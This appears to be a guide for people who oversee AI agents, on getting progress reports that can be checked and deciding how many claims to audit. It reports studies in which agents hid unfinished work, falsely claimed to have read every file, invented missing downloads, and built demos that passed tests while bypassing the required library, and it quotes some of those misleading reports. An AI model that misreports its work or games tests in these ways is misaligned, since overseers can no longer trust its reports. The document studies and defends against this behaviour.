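When using subagents, each of the six models hid the gaps in between 83% and 100% of its incomplete reviews. The combined rate was 93.8%, up from 80.7% without subagents. The change came from Anthropic's models, because OpenAI's almost never admitted a gap with or without subagents. When the Anthropic models worked alone, they either admitted the gap or falsely claimed to have read everything in all 159 of their incomplete reviews. With subagents, they left the gap unmentioned in 18 of 85.

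We would expect this pattern if gaps get lost between a subagent and its parent, but Smyth and colleagues' counts don't prove that this happened. A subagent may have failed to mention a gap, or the parent may have known about it and left it out. Delegation also changed which reviews stayed incomplete, and misleading reports were much more common on some tasks than on others. The variation between tasks is another reason not to treat the layers as independent, since a task that leads one agent to drop a caveat may well lead the next to do the same.

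An overseer should still prefer delegation for a large review, because it cut the total number of misleading reports from 276 to 183. Reports that admitted no gaps were also more trustworthy with subagents, since 69% of them (405 of 588) came from complete reviews, compared with 48% (258 of 534) without subagents. The main drawback of delegation is that when a review is incomplete, the report is less likely to say so.

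### How long a failure can stay hidden

Even with regular updates, an overseer can learn of a failure late if the reports don't reliably reveal it. Suppose an agent reports every two hours and a failure occurs at a random moment. If every report is honest, the overseer learns of the failure one hour later on average. If each report has only a 20% chance of revealing it, the overseer needs five reports on average, and the average delay grows to nine hours, because four more two-hour intervals follow the initial one-hour wait.

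If the agent reports every *T* hours and each report after a failure reveals it with probability *p*, the average delay between the failure and the report that reveals it is *T* × (1/*p* − 1/2) hours.

| Chance that a report reveals the failure | Average delay with a report every 2 hours | Average delay with a report every 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| **100%** | 1 hour | 15 minutes |
| **50%** | 3 hours | 45 minutes |
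| **20%** | 9 hours | 2.25 hours |
| **10%** | 19 hours | 4.75 hours |

Individual delays vary widely around these averages. If the agent reports every two hours and each report has a 20% chance of revealing an existing failure, about half of all failures are discovered within six hours, but 11% are still hidden after 20 hours. The agent may keep building on the faulty step until the failure is discovered, so a late discovery can mean redoing much more than that step.

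By this calculation, switching to half-hourly reports helps as much as raising the chance of disclosure from 20% to about 62%. But the calculation assumes that each report is an independent chance to reveal the failure, which is doubtful when one agent writes them all. If the agent misunderstood a test result at ten o'clock, it will probably still misunderstand it at half past ten. If it writes each update from the previous one, it will tend to repeat the omission, as the agents in Liu's games did. If each half-hourly report had only about a 5% chance of revealing the failure, half-hourly reports would reveal it no sooner than two-hourly reports with a 20% chance each.

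Some failures are also harder to disclose than others, which lengthens the average delay. Suppose that half of all failures each have a 35% chance of being revealed in any given report, and the other half have a 5% chance. The average chance is still 20%, but with a report every two hours, the average delay rises from 9 hours to about 22, because failures in the second half take an average of 39 hours to be revealed. If an agent never reports some kinds of failure, sending more reports will not reveal them.

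*The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes research in which employees were less likely to report a potential problem if they thought they were responsible for it or that there was still time to fix it. People therefore tend to keep quiet early on, when the news would be most useful. An AI agent causes the same delay when it retries a failing step and leaves the problem out of its interim update, whatever the reason.

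A warning can also arrive in time but not be passed on. HealthCare.gov, the website where Americans were to buy health insurance, broke down when it opened on October 1, 2013. A consulting firm had given a clear warning in late March, and some senior White House officials learned of it in April. According to some lawmakers, Congress was still being told in September that the project was on track.

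### Why projects stay "90% done"

Software developers have long joked about projects that stay 90% finished for most of their duration. *Positive Psychology in Information Technology Project Management* traces this "ninety percent" syndrome to 1988 work by Abdel-Hamid and treats it as one way project managers gloss over reality.

A team can keep reporting that a project is 90% done without anyone lying. Suppose it has worked for nine weeks and thinks one week remains, so it reports 90%. In the tenth week, it discovers that two parts don't fit together. After 18 weeks, it thinks two weeks remain, which is again 90%. Each estimate includes only the work the team knows about, and the team finds the difficult problems late. An agent that has written most of a program but hasn't yet run the parts together is in the same position.

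The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named a related error the planning fallacy. People underestimate how long their own tasks will take, even when they know that similar tasks took longer than planned. Surveys typically find that software projects need about 30% more effort than their managers estimated.

Managers may then make an optimistic estimate sound even better. Snow, Keil and Wallace (2007), in *The effects of optimistic and pessimistic biasing on software project status reporting*, studied 56 experienced software project managers. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, these managers biased their reports 60% of the time, and were more than twice as likely to make a project look better than it was as to make it look worse. More than 40% of their reports were therefore biased in the project's favor, in addition to any honest mistakes. The most accurate reports came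 from pessimists, whose pessimism tended to offset their errors in judging how the project was going.

The mum effect is researchers' name for the reluctance to pass on bad news about a troubled project. Employees want to look competent, and some have seen what happens to people who complain. One interviewee said he wrote many reports about a project's problems, and the managers then took him out to lunch, thanked him and let him go. Project managers also biased their reports more when the executive in charge had more power over their careers. Anandasivam and Premm surveyed 91 professionals who worked on government computer systems and found that people were more likely to bias their reports on large, important projects with few controls.

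### How good news keeps a failing job going

People often continue with a failing project because they have already spent so much on it, or because stopping would mean admitting that starting it was a mistake. Researchers call this escalation of commitment. Optimistic reports make it easier, but it can happen even when people report problems honestly. In three failed Canadian computer projects, participants told powerful decision makers about the problems while there was still time to change course, but their warnings didn't work. One employee recalled that many managers weren't willing to accept the problems because the project had such a high profile.

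Optimistic estimates can lead even an overseer who ignores the time already spent to put more time into a job than it is worth. Suppose the finished job is worth ten hours of the overseer's time, and the agent reports that it needs two more hours of help. The overseer agrees, since two hours is less than ten. If the agent gives the same estimate after every two hours, the overseer can agree ten times and spend 20 hours. Each decision looks sensible if the overseer believes the latest estimate. The overseer can see the problem only by comparing that estimate with the earlier ones, all of which were wrong.

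### Developers who misjudged their own speed

An overseer's own impression of how the work is going can also be too favorable, so it may not correct an optimistic report. The best-known evidence comes from METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 experienced developers completed 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers randomly decided whether developers could use AI tools on each task. When AI tools were allowed, most developers used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Claude models of the time.

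Before they started, the developers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had saved them 20%. But tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with an uncertainty range from 2% to 39%. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI would therefore have taken 119 minutes with it, based on the measurements, but 80 based on the developers' impression. Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers 38%.

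The measured times were the developers' own records of how long each task took, and these records contradicted their overall impression. No developer did the same task both with and without AI, so none could see the difference in time directly. It appeared only when Becker and colleagues compared the two sets of tasks and adjusted for their difficulty.

The slowdown is no longer a good guide to current tools. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, which began in August 2025 and included ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The raw results suggested that AI now cut task time by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones, although both uncertainty ranges included no effect.

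METR considers even these figures unreliable. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. The experiment therefore missed many of the cases where AI helped most. METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but says its data are very weak evidence of how much.

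The update doesn't show that developers have become better at judging their own speed. METR still warns that developers' estimates can be quite unreliable, and some participants found it hard to say how long a task had taken because they worked on something else while an agent was running. Most people who oversee long jobs also do other work in the meantime. They may feel that an agent is saving them time without counting the hours they spend writing instructions, checking the work and fixing it, which makes an optimistic report easier to believe.

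### How far agents resemble human staff

Agents and human staff both tend to make their work sound better than it is. People do this because good news helps their careers, and agents probably do it because good news earned higher scores in training. In both cases, the error can grow on large jobs that nobody watches closely. An overseer can therefore apply the basic lesson from research on project managers, which is not to treat a favorable report as independent confirmation that the work is going well.

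The remedies carry over less well to agents. Managers can get more candid reports by building trust and not punishing people who bring bad news, because staff adjust their reports to the reaction they expect. An agent has no career to protect and usually doesn't remember how an overseer reacted last week. Responding kindly when it admits a gap won't make its next report more honest unless something preserves the lesson, such as written instructions or further training.

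The difference also has an advantage when reports are audited. In a study of state government projects, aggressive audits made staff more defensive. They tried to mislead the auditors, who responded with closer scrutiny, and the staff then hid even more. An agent won't become defensive because of an earlier audit, so an overseer can check every report without making later ones less candid, as long as nobody uses the results to train the agent.

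MIT Sloan Management Review advises executives to ask several people at different levels of a project and to trust a report more if they all agree. This works because colleagues have seen different parts of the work and have different reasons to speak or keep quiet. Agreement between two copies of the same model is weaker evidence, and it adds almost nothing if the second copy reads only the first one's summary.

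Human staff may know about a problem and deliberately wait to mention it, which is why so much of the research is about motives. An agent may omit something out of learned habit or because it lost the information, and an overseer often can't tell which. But agents leave a much fuller record than people do, so an overseer who doubts a report can usually look up the commands the agent ran and the results it saw, while a manager who doubts an employee's account has to rely largely on what people remember.

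## Asking for a report that can be checked

An overseer can usually look up what an agent did, but this takes much less time if the report points to the relevant records. The overseer can arrange this before the run starts by deciding what counts as finished, what evidence the agent must give, when it should report and how to word the request. These choices mainly make false claims easier to find. Some also make them rarer, though none of the instructions in the experiments below eliminated them.

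### Finished items instead of a percentage

An agent that reports a job as 80% done has given an estimate, which the overseer can't look up in the transcript. A list that marks each item as finished or unfinished is easier to check. If the list shows that 32 of 40 files are finished, the overseer can calculate the percentage from it, but couldn't tell from "80%" alone which eight files are left.

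Each item needs a test that two people would apply in the same way. "The form, the control for adding entries and the control for editing them each offer a drop-down list" has such a test, while "Improve the domain page" does not. If the item had been worded this way, the agent that changed one form and announced that all changes were in place would have had to make a separate claim about each control.

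Writing the list takes time, and the overseer has to know the job well enough to divide it up. On unfamiliar work, the agent can propose a list for the overseer to correct before the run, although that list may leave out the hard parts. A count can also mislead if the last eight files take longer than the first 32. The evidence for using a list is indirect. Smyth and colleagues could measure false claims because an agent had either opened a file or not, but they didn't compare lists with percentages.

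### What a pointer to evidence has to name

For each finished item, the agent should point to its evidence, such as a page and sentence, a line of code, or a command and its output. Yang and colleagues' rule for settling disputed claims suggests that the pointer should also identify the target, its state, and the conditions of the check. They counted a later check as evidence only if all three were the same, allowing for any changes in between.

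The claim "tests pass" omits details a reader needs to check it. A useful report states the version of the program, the command, whether it ran the real program or a stand-in, and whether the agent changed anything afterwards. Missing details can make a claim impossible to settle. Yang and colleagues had to leave 56 of 395 disputed claims unresolved because the records didn't establish the state of the work.

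A report can point to the wrong evidence for a correct claim. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) describes an AI auditor that must quote short, exact passages from a policy and list its other evidence separately. This separation exposed reports that described the policy correctly but cited invalid evidence. The overseer therefore has to check the cited evidence before relying on it.

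Overseers can also improve the tool output that agents work from, because agents tend to repeat its wording. If a checking program prints "No errors found" after skipping most of the files, the agent may report that there are no errors. A message such as "Checked 12 of 40 files, found no errors, skipped 28" makes that mistake less likely.

*Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) tested this by giving agents tool output with misleading wording and with clear wording. When the wording was misleading, agents overclaimed in 62% to 100% of answers, depending on the type of claim. Clear wording cut the rate to 8% for claims about scope, 0% for completeness and 20% for uncertainty, but agents still made false claims about where an identifier came from in 94% of answers. Rewriting a tool's messages takes some work, but the overseer has to do it only once.

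Pointers also make reports longer, so one per item is usually enough.

### Gaps and assumptions

The overseer should also ask for a separate list of everything the agent didn't do or didn't verify. Without one, an agent can hide a gap by choosing verbs that don't clearly claim it read everything. In one OverclaimBench run, Gemini 3.1 Pro reported that it had "cross-checked the 240 lemma files" after opening 21 of them. In another, it reported that it had "evaluated the 210 issue packets" after opening 24 of 519 documents.

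If the overseer requires a list of the files the agent didn't open, the agent has to name them or write "none". A false "none" is still misleading, but the overseer can disprove it by finding one unopened file.

Claude Opus 5 gave a better account of its review of the payments program. It reported reading about 100 files in full and only searching the other 120 or so for particular problems, which it named. The 54 files it never opened were all in the second group. It still missed two of the four planted defects, both in files it had read.

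Smyth and colleagues asked every agent how it had scoped its review, yet most reports on incomplete reviews were still misleading. The question may have helped, since they did no runs without it for comparison. The result shows only that a general question about scope isn't enough. They didn't test requiring agents to list the files they hadn't opened.

Agents can also list gaps in vague terms. Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, found that agents sometimes mentioned a limitation without making clear that they had skipped part of the task. When an AI reviewer objected, the agents often called the gap future work or blamed a time limit that didn't exist. The overseer can ask the agent to label each gap as "not attempted", "tried and failed" or "done but not checked". Greenblatt eventually found ways to get much more complete work, but they slowed the agents down and caused other problems.

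The report should also list assumptions, but only those that would change the result if they were wrong. Otherwise, the important ones may get lost among trivial ones. The list is most useful in the first report, when correcting a mistake still takes little work.

### When reports are due

An overseer can ask for reports at milestones, at fixed times or before particular steps.

| When the agent reports | What speaks for it | What it costs |
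|---|---|---|
| **After each milestone** | The agent has a finished item to show evidence for | No report arrives if the agent gets stuck before the milestone |
| **At fixed times** | The overseer hears about a stuck job too | Half-finished work is hard to check, and each report interrupts somebody |
| **Before a step that is hard to undo** | The overseer can still prevent the damage | The agent has to wait for an answer |

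These options work well together. An overseer might ask for a report after each milestone or after two hours, whichever comes first, and require approval before the agent deletes data, sends a message or makes a payment. More frequent reports reveal a failure sooner only if each one contains fresh evidence.

An experiment by Guo and colleagues offers some support for milestones. When they removed the second task from jobs with an impossible download, the share of runs that hid the failed download fell from 90% to 70% for one version of DeepSeek and from 90% to 76% for Kimi-k2, but only from 62.5% to 60% for GLM-4.5. The researchers suspected that the second task had given agents something more favorable to report.

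This suggests asking for a report on each step that later work depends on. The evidence is indirect, because Guo and colleagues shortened the job instead of adding a report. Agents invented the missing file at least as often as before, so a report on a download still needs evidence of where the file came from.

A written instruction to wait may not be enough for steps that are hard to undo, because agents sometimes break explicit instructions. Where the software allows it, the overseer should block those steps until someone approves them. The list of blocked steps should be short, because people who get too many approval requests may start approving them without checking.

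### Wording that does not suggest the answer

An overseer can ask for a report without suggesting what it should conclude. "Confirm that the data moved correctly so we can launch tonight" reveals that the overseer hopes for a yes, and "Find your mistake" implies that there is one. A more neutral request is "For each table, state whether all the data moved and how you checked." The overseer should still explain what standard the work has to meet.

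*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) describes related behavior in reports that agents wrote from published sources. When a question assumed that one option must be better, such as which of two methods "appears more promising and why", agents tended to drop important qualifications to justify a choice. The researchers noticed this while reading the reports and didn't compare different wordings of the same question.

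Guo and colleagues found that a fixed answer format can also lead agents to hide failures. An overseer who needs a fixed format can add "could not determine" as an option, although the researchers didn't test this. Neutral wording takes little effort, but the overseer should expect to follow up on more unresolved answers.

### Experiments that changed the instruction

Overseers can also tell an agent to be accurate, as Guo and colleagues did with three models. Singha Roy and colleagues told two models to match the strength of their conclusions to the evidence. They tested this instruction both with agents that searched the web as usual and with agents that were given the full text of the documents they had cited.

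*Trilemma* (2026) tested a harder case, in which agents pursued a goal for an employee whose reason was confidential. The agents could argue for the goal only by misleading others, revealing the reason or refusing to explain themselves. The researchers added an explicit instruction to be honest.

| Instruction | What the researchers measured | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Don't guess, and report problems** (Guo and colleagues) | Hidden failures, range for three models | 64% to 83% | 25% to 50% |
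| **Match conclusions to evidence**, with web search (Singha Roy and colleagues) | Materially overstated conclusions | GPT-5.6-luna 29%, Claude Sonnet 5 61% | GPT-5.6-luna 26%, Claude Sonnet 5 44% |
| **Match conclusions to evidence**, with full documents (Singha Roy and colleagues) | Materially overstated conclusions | GPT-5.6-luna 23%, Claude Sonnet 5 51% | GPT-5.6-luna 12%, Claude Sonnet 5 25% |
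| **Be honest**, despite a secret to keep (*Trilemma*) | Agents that made false claims | 30% | 28% |

The instruction to match conclusions to evidence worked best when the agents had the full documents. In ordinary web searches, GPT-5.6-luna had opened only 19% of the documents it cited and Sonnet 5 only 2%, so they often hadn't seen the qualifications they were supposed to report. For the same reason, an overseer who wants an accurate statement about test coverage should make sure the agent's tools show what the tests cover. The improved reports were 1.3 to 1.4 times as long as the originals.

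The exact rates are uncertain because an AI judge scored the conclusions, and when it found material overstatement, a human reviewer agreed only 62% of the time. But the same judge scored every condition, so the comparison between conditions is more reliable than any single rate.

The instruction in *Trilemma* made no clear difference, probably because honesty conflicted with the agents' other orders. An overseer can create a milder conflict by asking for honest reporting and also telling the agent not to stop until everything works. It is better to tell the agent that an incomplete result is acceptable if it labels the result as incomplete.

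### Agents that deliver what is checked

A list of checks can also distort the work itself. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, gave the same programming job to two versions of GitHub Copilot CLI, a commercial coding agent, one running on Claude Opus 4.7 and the other on GPT-5.5. The agents had to rebuild an interactive data table for web pages in a different framework. The instructions called for a library of parts that other programs could reuse and explicitly ruled out a demonstration that only worked as a whole.

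The researchers had 222 automated tests that operated the table in a browser. The tests needed a demo page, which was supposed to use the library. Each agent did the job nine times: three times without access to the tests, three times with access and a note to treat them as "a development aid, not as the goal", and three times with access and looser instructions. Agents with access could run the tests and see their names and whether each one passed, but not how they worked.

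Ma and colleagues then checked whether the demo used the library for four functions, which were selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation.

| Access to the tests | Tests passed, out of 222 | Runs in which the demo bypassed the library for at least one function |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 148 to 189 | 0 of 6 |
| **Available, with the note** | 161 to 222 | 2 of 6 |
| **Available, with looser instructions** | 221 or 222 | 5 of 6 |

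In the run that scored 161, the agent never ran the available tests. The other 11 runs with access all scored at least 221, but in seven of them, some functions worked only because the agent had built them into the demo. Of the 44 functions in those 11 runs, eight were missing from the library and 12 were in the library but unused.

To confirm that the unused code did nothing, the researchers disabled it and reran the tests. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed. When they did the same in a Claude run whose demo used the library, 12 of the 29 failed.

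The final reports hid the problem. In one run, GPT-5.5 reported that it had built "standalone table primitives, sorting, selection, resizing" and that 222 tests had passed. The test count was nearly right, since the researchers' scoring found 221 passes, but the agent had delivered a single 1,758-line file and no library.

Hiding the tests wasn't a good solution either. Agents that couldn't see them built real libraries, but 33 to 74 of the tested behaviors were missing or wrong. One agent, with 33 missing or wrong, had considered testing its work in a browser but decided that its simpler tests were enough.

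An overseer should therefore give the agent useful checks and also ask for evidence of whatever those checks don't cover. For this job, the report could state that the demo uses the library for sorting and name the tests that fail when the agent disables the library's sorting code. That evidence is hard to produce honestly if the demo doesn't use the library.

The study covers only 18 runs of one task, and Ma and colleagues leave open how common the behavior is. In the runs without test access, the researchers built the demos themselves, so those agents had no demo in which to take the shortcut. The looser instructions also differed from the stricter ones in several ways, so the note alone may not explain why fewer of the runs that included it bypassed the library.

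### A 40-file review, requested in two ways

The requests and reports in this example are invented. A manager has 40 supplier contracts and needs to know which ones renew automatically. The manager first writes:

> Please review the 40 contracts and confirm that there are no problems with the renewal terms.

The agent might report:

> I reviewed all 40 contracts and cross-checked the renewal terms. Most follow the standard template, and I found no major problems.

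The manager can't tell which contracts the agent read, which ones differ from the template or what it would consider a major problem. A better request would be:

> For each of the 40 contracts, state whether it renews automatically and how much notice we must give to cancel. Mark a contract as finished only if you have read every page and can quote the sentence that supports your answer, with its page number. List separately any contracts you did not finish, any answers you could not verify, and any assumptions that would change an answer. An incomplete review is fine if you mark it as incomplete. Report after the first five contracts and again at the end. Do not contact any supplier without my approval.

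The final report could then begin like this:

| Contract | Status | Renews automatically? | Notice | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Finished | Yes | 60 days | Page 7: "renews for one year unless either party gives 60 days' notice" |
| **2** | Finished | No | None | Page 3: "ends on 31 March 2027 without further notice" |
| **3** | Not finished | Unknown | Unknown | Tried and failed: pages 4 to 9 are unreadable scans |
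| **4** | Not finished | Unknown | Unknown | Not attempted |

After the remaining 36 lines, the agent adds:

> I finished 36 contracts. I did not finish contracts 3, 4, 18 and 29. I could not verify the notice period in contract 11, because it mentions an amendment that is not in the folder. I assumed that "30 days" means calendar days, not working days.

This request takes a few minutes longer to write, and the report takes longer to read. But the manager can decide how many lines are worth checking, then open contract 1 at page 7 and look for the sentence. The manager also knows which four contracts still need work.

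Some answers remain harder to check than others. The quotation from contract 1 is good evidence that the contract renews automatically, but the quotation from contract 2 is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because a clause on a later page could extend the contract. To rely on that "no", the manager has to read the rest of the contract or at least check in the transcript that the agent opened every page.

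## Deciding how much of a report to check

Pointers to evidence make each check quicker, but an overseer with 40 claims and an hour to check them still has to leave most unchecked. How much to check depends on how likely the claims are to be false, how much harm a false one would do and how long a check takes. Rough estimates are often enough, because many of the decisions are clear-cut.

### What a claim of completion is worth

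An agent's claim that it has finished a job is more reliable the less often the agent makes that claim about unfinished jobs. Suppose an agent finishes a share *f* of its jobs, and claims completion on a share *t* of the finished jobs and a share *u* of the unfinished ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in light of evidence, gives the chance that a claim of completion is true as *ft* / (*ft* + (1 − *f*)*u*).

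This rule gives the 47% ceiling for claims of full coverage in OverclaimBench, by Smyth and colleagues. Of the 1,140 runs, 366 were complete reviews, so *f* was 0.32. The other 774 runs produced 409 false claims of full coverage, so *u* was 0.53. If every complete review came with a claim of full coverage, *t* is 1 and the chance that such a claim is true is 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.68 × 0.53), or 47%. If only 80% did, the chance is 42%.

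The rule can also be written with odds. Before the agent claims anything, the odds that a review is complete are 366 to 774, or about 1 to 2.1. The claim multiplies the odds by *t*/*u*, which is at most 1.9, so it raises them to at most about 1 to 1.1. The claim by itself is weak evidence, and the odds after it still depend heavily on how often the agent finishes this kind of job.

On easier work, the same claim deserves far more trust. If an agent finishes 90% of its jobs and falsely claims completion on 53% of the rest, its claim raises the odds that a job is finished from 9:1 to 17:1, so the claim is true 94% of the time.

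| Work | Jobs finished | Unfinished jobs with a false claim of completion | Highest chance that a claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OverclaimBench, main test** | 32% | 53% | 47% |
| **OverclaimBench, subagents forbidden** | 43% | 61% | 55% |
| **OverclaimBench, subagents required** | 68% | 50% | 81% |
| **Easier work (invented)** | 90% | 53% | 94% |

### When a check pays for itself

A check is worth doing if it saves more time on average than it takes. The average saving is the chance that the claim is false, times the chance that the check finds the error, times the hours saved by finding it.

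Suppose a claim has a 20% chance of being false, a ten-minute check would find the error 80% of the time, and finding it now would save 120 minutes of later work. The check saves 0.2 × 0.8 × 120 = 19.2 minutes on average and takes 10, for a net gain of 9.2 minutes. It breaks even when the chance of a false claim is 10 / (0.8 × 120), or about 10%. If these times and the detection rate hold, an overseer should check a claim of completion on work like that in OverclaimBench, where at least 53% of such claims were false. On the easier job, where about 6% are false, the check takes more time than it saves on average.

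*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) uses a similar rule in a mathematical model of a worker who delegates tasks to AI. There, a worker who finds an error has to redo the task, which takes time and may fail, so the loss avoided is smaller than the full loss from the error. If an undetected error would lose the worker 150 minutes and fixing it now takes 30, catching it saves 120 minutes.

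Huang and colleagues also assume that checking has diminishing returns, because obvious errors turn up early and the rest take more work to find. One formula they use for the chance of finding an error is 1 − e^(−α*s*), where *s* is the effort spent and α reflects the checker's skill. For a check that finds 80% of errors in ten minutes, the formula gives 55% after five minutes and 91% after fifteen. In the example, the first five minutes of checking would save about 13 minutes on average, the next five about 6, and the five after that fewer than 3.

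The 80% figure may be too high. Participants who used the checklist by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues rejected only 13 of 24 wrong answers. At that rate, the ten-minute check gains three minutes instead of nine.

An overseer may also check too little because somebody else bears the loss, so the calculation should include everyone's losses. If a client would lose 70 of the 120 minutes, the check takes the overseer ten minutes and saves them only eight of their own. Huang and colleagues show that a worker can rationally skip checks that the employer would want. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly treats skimming as a cost-benefit decision, and describes research in which people engaged more when checking took less effort or the consequences of an error were more salient.

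Some checks take too much time or expertise to be practical. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of automating work is falling, while scarce expertise and slow feedback push up the cost of verifying it. When a check is impractical, an overseer can sometimes reduce the possible loss instead, for example by having the agent work on a copy of the data.

### Errors that nobody can reverse

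Suppose an agent reports that it has backed up a set of customer records, and the next step is to delete the originals. If the report is wrong, staff will need 40 hours, or 2,400 minutes, to reconstruct what they can. With the same 20% chance that the claim is false and 80% chance of catching a false claim, the ten-minute check now saves 374 minutes on average, after subtracting the time it takes. It would still save time if only one such claim in 190 were false. Under the same formula for diminishing returns, the best length for a check rises from about 8 minutes to about 27.

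The check has to come before the deletion. Afterwards, it can find the same error but avoid almost none of the loss.

Averages are also a poor guide when a single loss would be ruinous, because later savings can't make up for it. The PCAOB, which oversees auditors of US public companies, has a sampling standard, *AS 2315*, that requires auditors to examine every item for which they can't justify the risk of relying on a sample and lets them sample the rest. An overseer can likewise check every claim that an irreversible step depends on.

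### How many items to sample

If the remaining claims are all alike and the overseer knows how likely each is to be false, then under the cost rule either all of them are worth checking or none are. W. E. Deming, a critic of sampling in factories, proposed a similar threshold between no inspection and full inspection in 1986 (recounted in Baudin, 2017). But an overseer seldom knows the error rate of a particular report, and checking a sample helps to estimate it.

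Suppose a report marks 40 contracts as finished and four of the entries are false. Checking ten entries at random finds at least one false entry 70% of the time. The first check has a 36 in 40 chance of landing on a true entry. If it does, the second has a 35 in 39 chance, and so on. Multiplying the ten fractions gives a 30% chance of missing all four false entries.

| Entries checked, out of 40 | Chance of finding the only false entry | Chance of finding at least one of two | Chance of finding at least one of four |
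|---|---|---|---|
| **5** | 13% | 24% | 43% |
| **10** | 25% | 44% | 70% |
| **20** | 50% | 76% | 95% |
| **30** | 75% | 94% | More than 99% |

A random sample is therefore a reasonable way to find out whether a report is generally careless, but a poor way to find one serious error. The table assumes that the overseer recognizes every false entry they check. If they recognize only 80% of those, they will find at least one of four false entries in ten checks 60% of the time.

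A report that passes a partial check may still contain errors. In *More Claims, Less Evidence*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) use Bayes' rule to calculate how much a pass should raise confidence in a report. Suppose half of all 40-entry reports are free of errors and the other half contain two false entries each. If ten entries are checked at random, a report with two false entries passes 56% of the time. A pass therefore raises the chance that the report is free of errors from 50% to only 64%.

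Bańka and Chudziak show that passing a check is weaker evidence that a report is accurate when the report is longer, if the number of errors and checks stays the same. If a report is equally likely to have two false claims or none, checking five claims and finding no errors raises the chance that it has none from 50% to 82% for a report with ten claims, but only to 53% for one with 80. To reach 80%, the reader has to check 5 claims out of 10 or 40 out of 80. If the number of false claims grows in proportion to the report's length, the chance after five checks falls much less, from 82% for ten claims to 76% for 80.

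So an agent can make a report more likely to pass by adding true but trivial statements. The overseer can avoid this by sampling only the claims that matter to the decision.

If the sample contains a false entry, the overseer should check more of the report. The PCAOB tells auditors to project the errors in a sample onto the whole. By the same method, an overseer who finds one false entry in a sample of ten would estimate about four in a report of 40 entries. Auditors must also reconsider their plan if they find more errors than they expected.

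### Which items to choose

An overseer who can guess where the errors are should check those items more heavily. Suppose ten of the 40 contracts are long and badly scanned, and three of the four false entries concern them. Seven random checks among these ten and three among the other 30 find at least one false entry 99% of the time, compared with 70% for ten checks spread at random over all 40. If the guess is wrong and all four false entries concern the other 30, the same split finds one only 36% of the time, so the overseer should always check a few items that look safe.

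Hard and tedious items deserve extra checks because a false claim saves the agent the most work there. So do items where a missed error would do more harm. When time is short, the overseer can rank checks by the average time they save per minute of checking. The ten-minute check that saves 19.2 minutes saves about 1.9 minutes per minute, so a two-minute check that saves 6 minutes, or 3 per minute, should come first.

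The overseer should draw the sample from the original list of work, because a sample of the report's own entries can't reveal a contract the agent left out. Auditors face the same problem when they look for missing sales. The PCAOB suggests starting from shipping documents, which also cover goods the company shipped but never recorded as sold.

The choice of what to check should also be hard to predict. The PCAOB's *AS 2301*, a standard on responding to risk, tells auditors to vary their timing, test some items they would normally skip and perform some procedures unannounced. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) proposes software that selects checks partly at random, on the grounds that predictable audits are useless against an agent that games them.

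Predictable checks can distort the work even if the agent isn't trying to deceive anyone. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, agents that could run the tests built what the tests measured and often neglected the rest of the job. An overseer should therefore choose the sample only after the report arrives, using a random number generator to pick the items within each group.

### Reports that should trigger an audit

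The idea that some reports should trigger an audit comes from the economics of costly verification. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) considers an investor and a firm in a setting where only the firm knows how much its project earned. An audit would reveal the amount, but it costs money. If the firm could pay the investor less just by reporting a bad result, it would always report one.

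Townsend's solution is a contract in which the firm makes a fixed payment and isn't audited if the project does well. If the firm reports that it did badly, it is audited and pays less. Ordinary debt works roughly like this. A lender who receives the agreed payments doesn't need to verify the firm's profits, but a bankruptcy leads to a costly examination. In insurance, the customer's claim for a loss triggers the examination.

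Lenders audit borrowers who report bad news, because borrowers have a reason to fake it. An AI agent usually has a reason to fake good news instead, because training has probably rewarded claims of success. An overseer should therefore check an agent's claims of completion more often than its admissions of failure.

Townsend also showed that auditing a random selection of the suspicious reports can be better than auditing all of them. As with a grader that penalizes false claims, the threat of an audit deters lying if the chance of being caught and the penalty are large enough to make lying a bad choice. An agent in everyday use faces no such penalty unless someone puts one into its training or instructions, so the overseer can't count on deterrence and benefits mainly from the errors that the checks find.

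More recent research adjusts the amount of checking to the report. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) sets a separate audit probability for each type of report, with either a cost per audit or a fixed budget. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies customers who pay an AI provider by performance and can't see which model it used. The customer starts with a cheap evaluation, such as a few tests, and pays for a detailed one only when the first result warrants it.

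An overseer can check the 40 contracts in the same way. Suppose a one-minute look at each quotation flags three of the four false entries and two true ones, and a full check takes ten minutes. Looking at all 40 and fully checking the five flagged entries takes 90 minutes and finds three errors. Fully checking nine entries chosen at random takes just as long and finds 0.9 errors on average.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

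Errors in a report often have a common cause. If an agent's reports average four false entries out of 40, every report could have four, or one report in ten could have 40 and the others none. In the second case, checking one entry in a report reveals as much as checking ten. But if the agent misunderstood only one type of contract, a sample without that type will miss every error.

Two checks can also miss the same errors. Two independent checks that each find 80% of errors find 96% between them, but if both rely on the same misleading test output, the second adds almost nothing. The PCAOB warns that auditors can miss errors even when they examine every item, because they may use the wrong procedure or fail to recognize an error.

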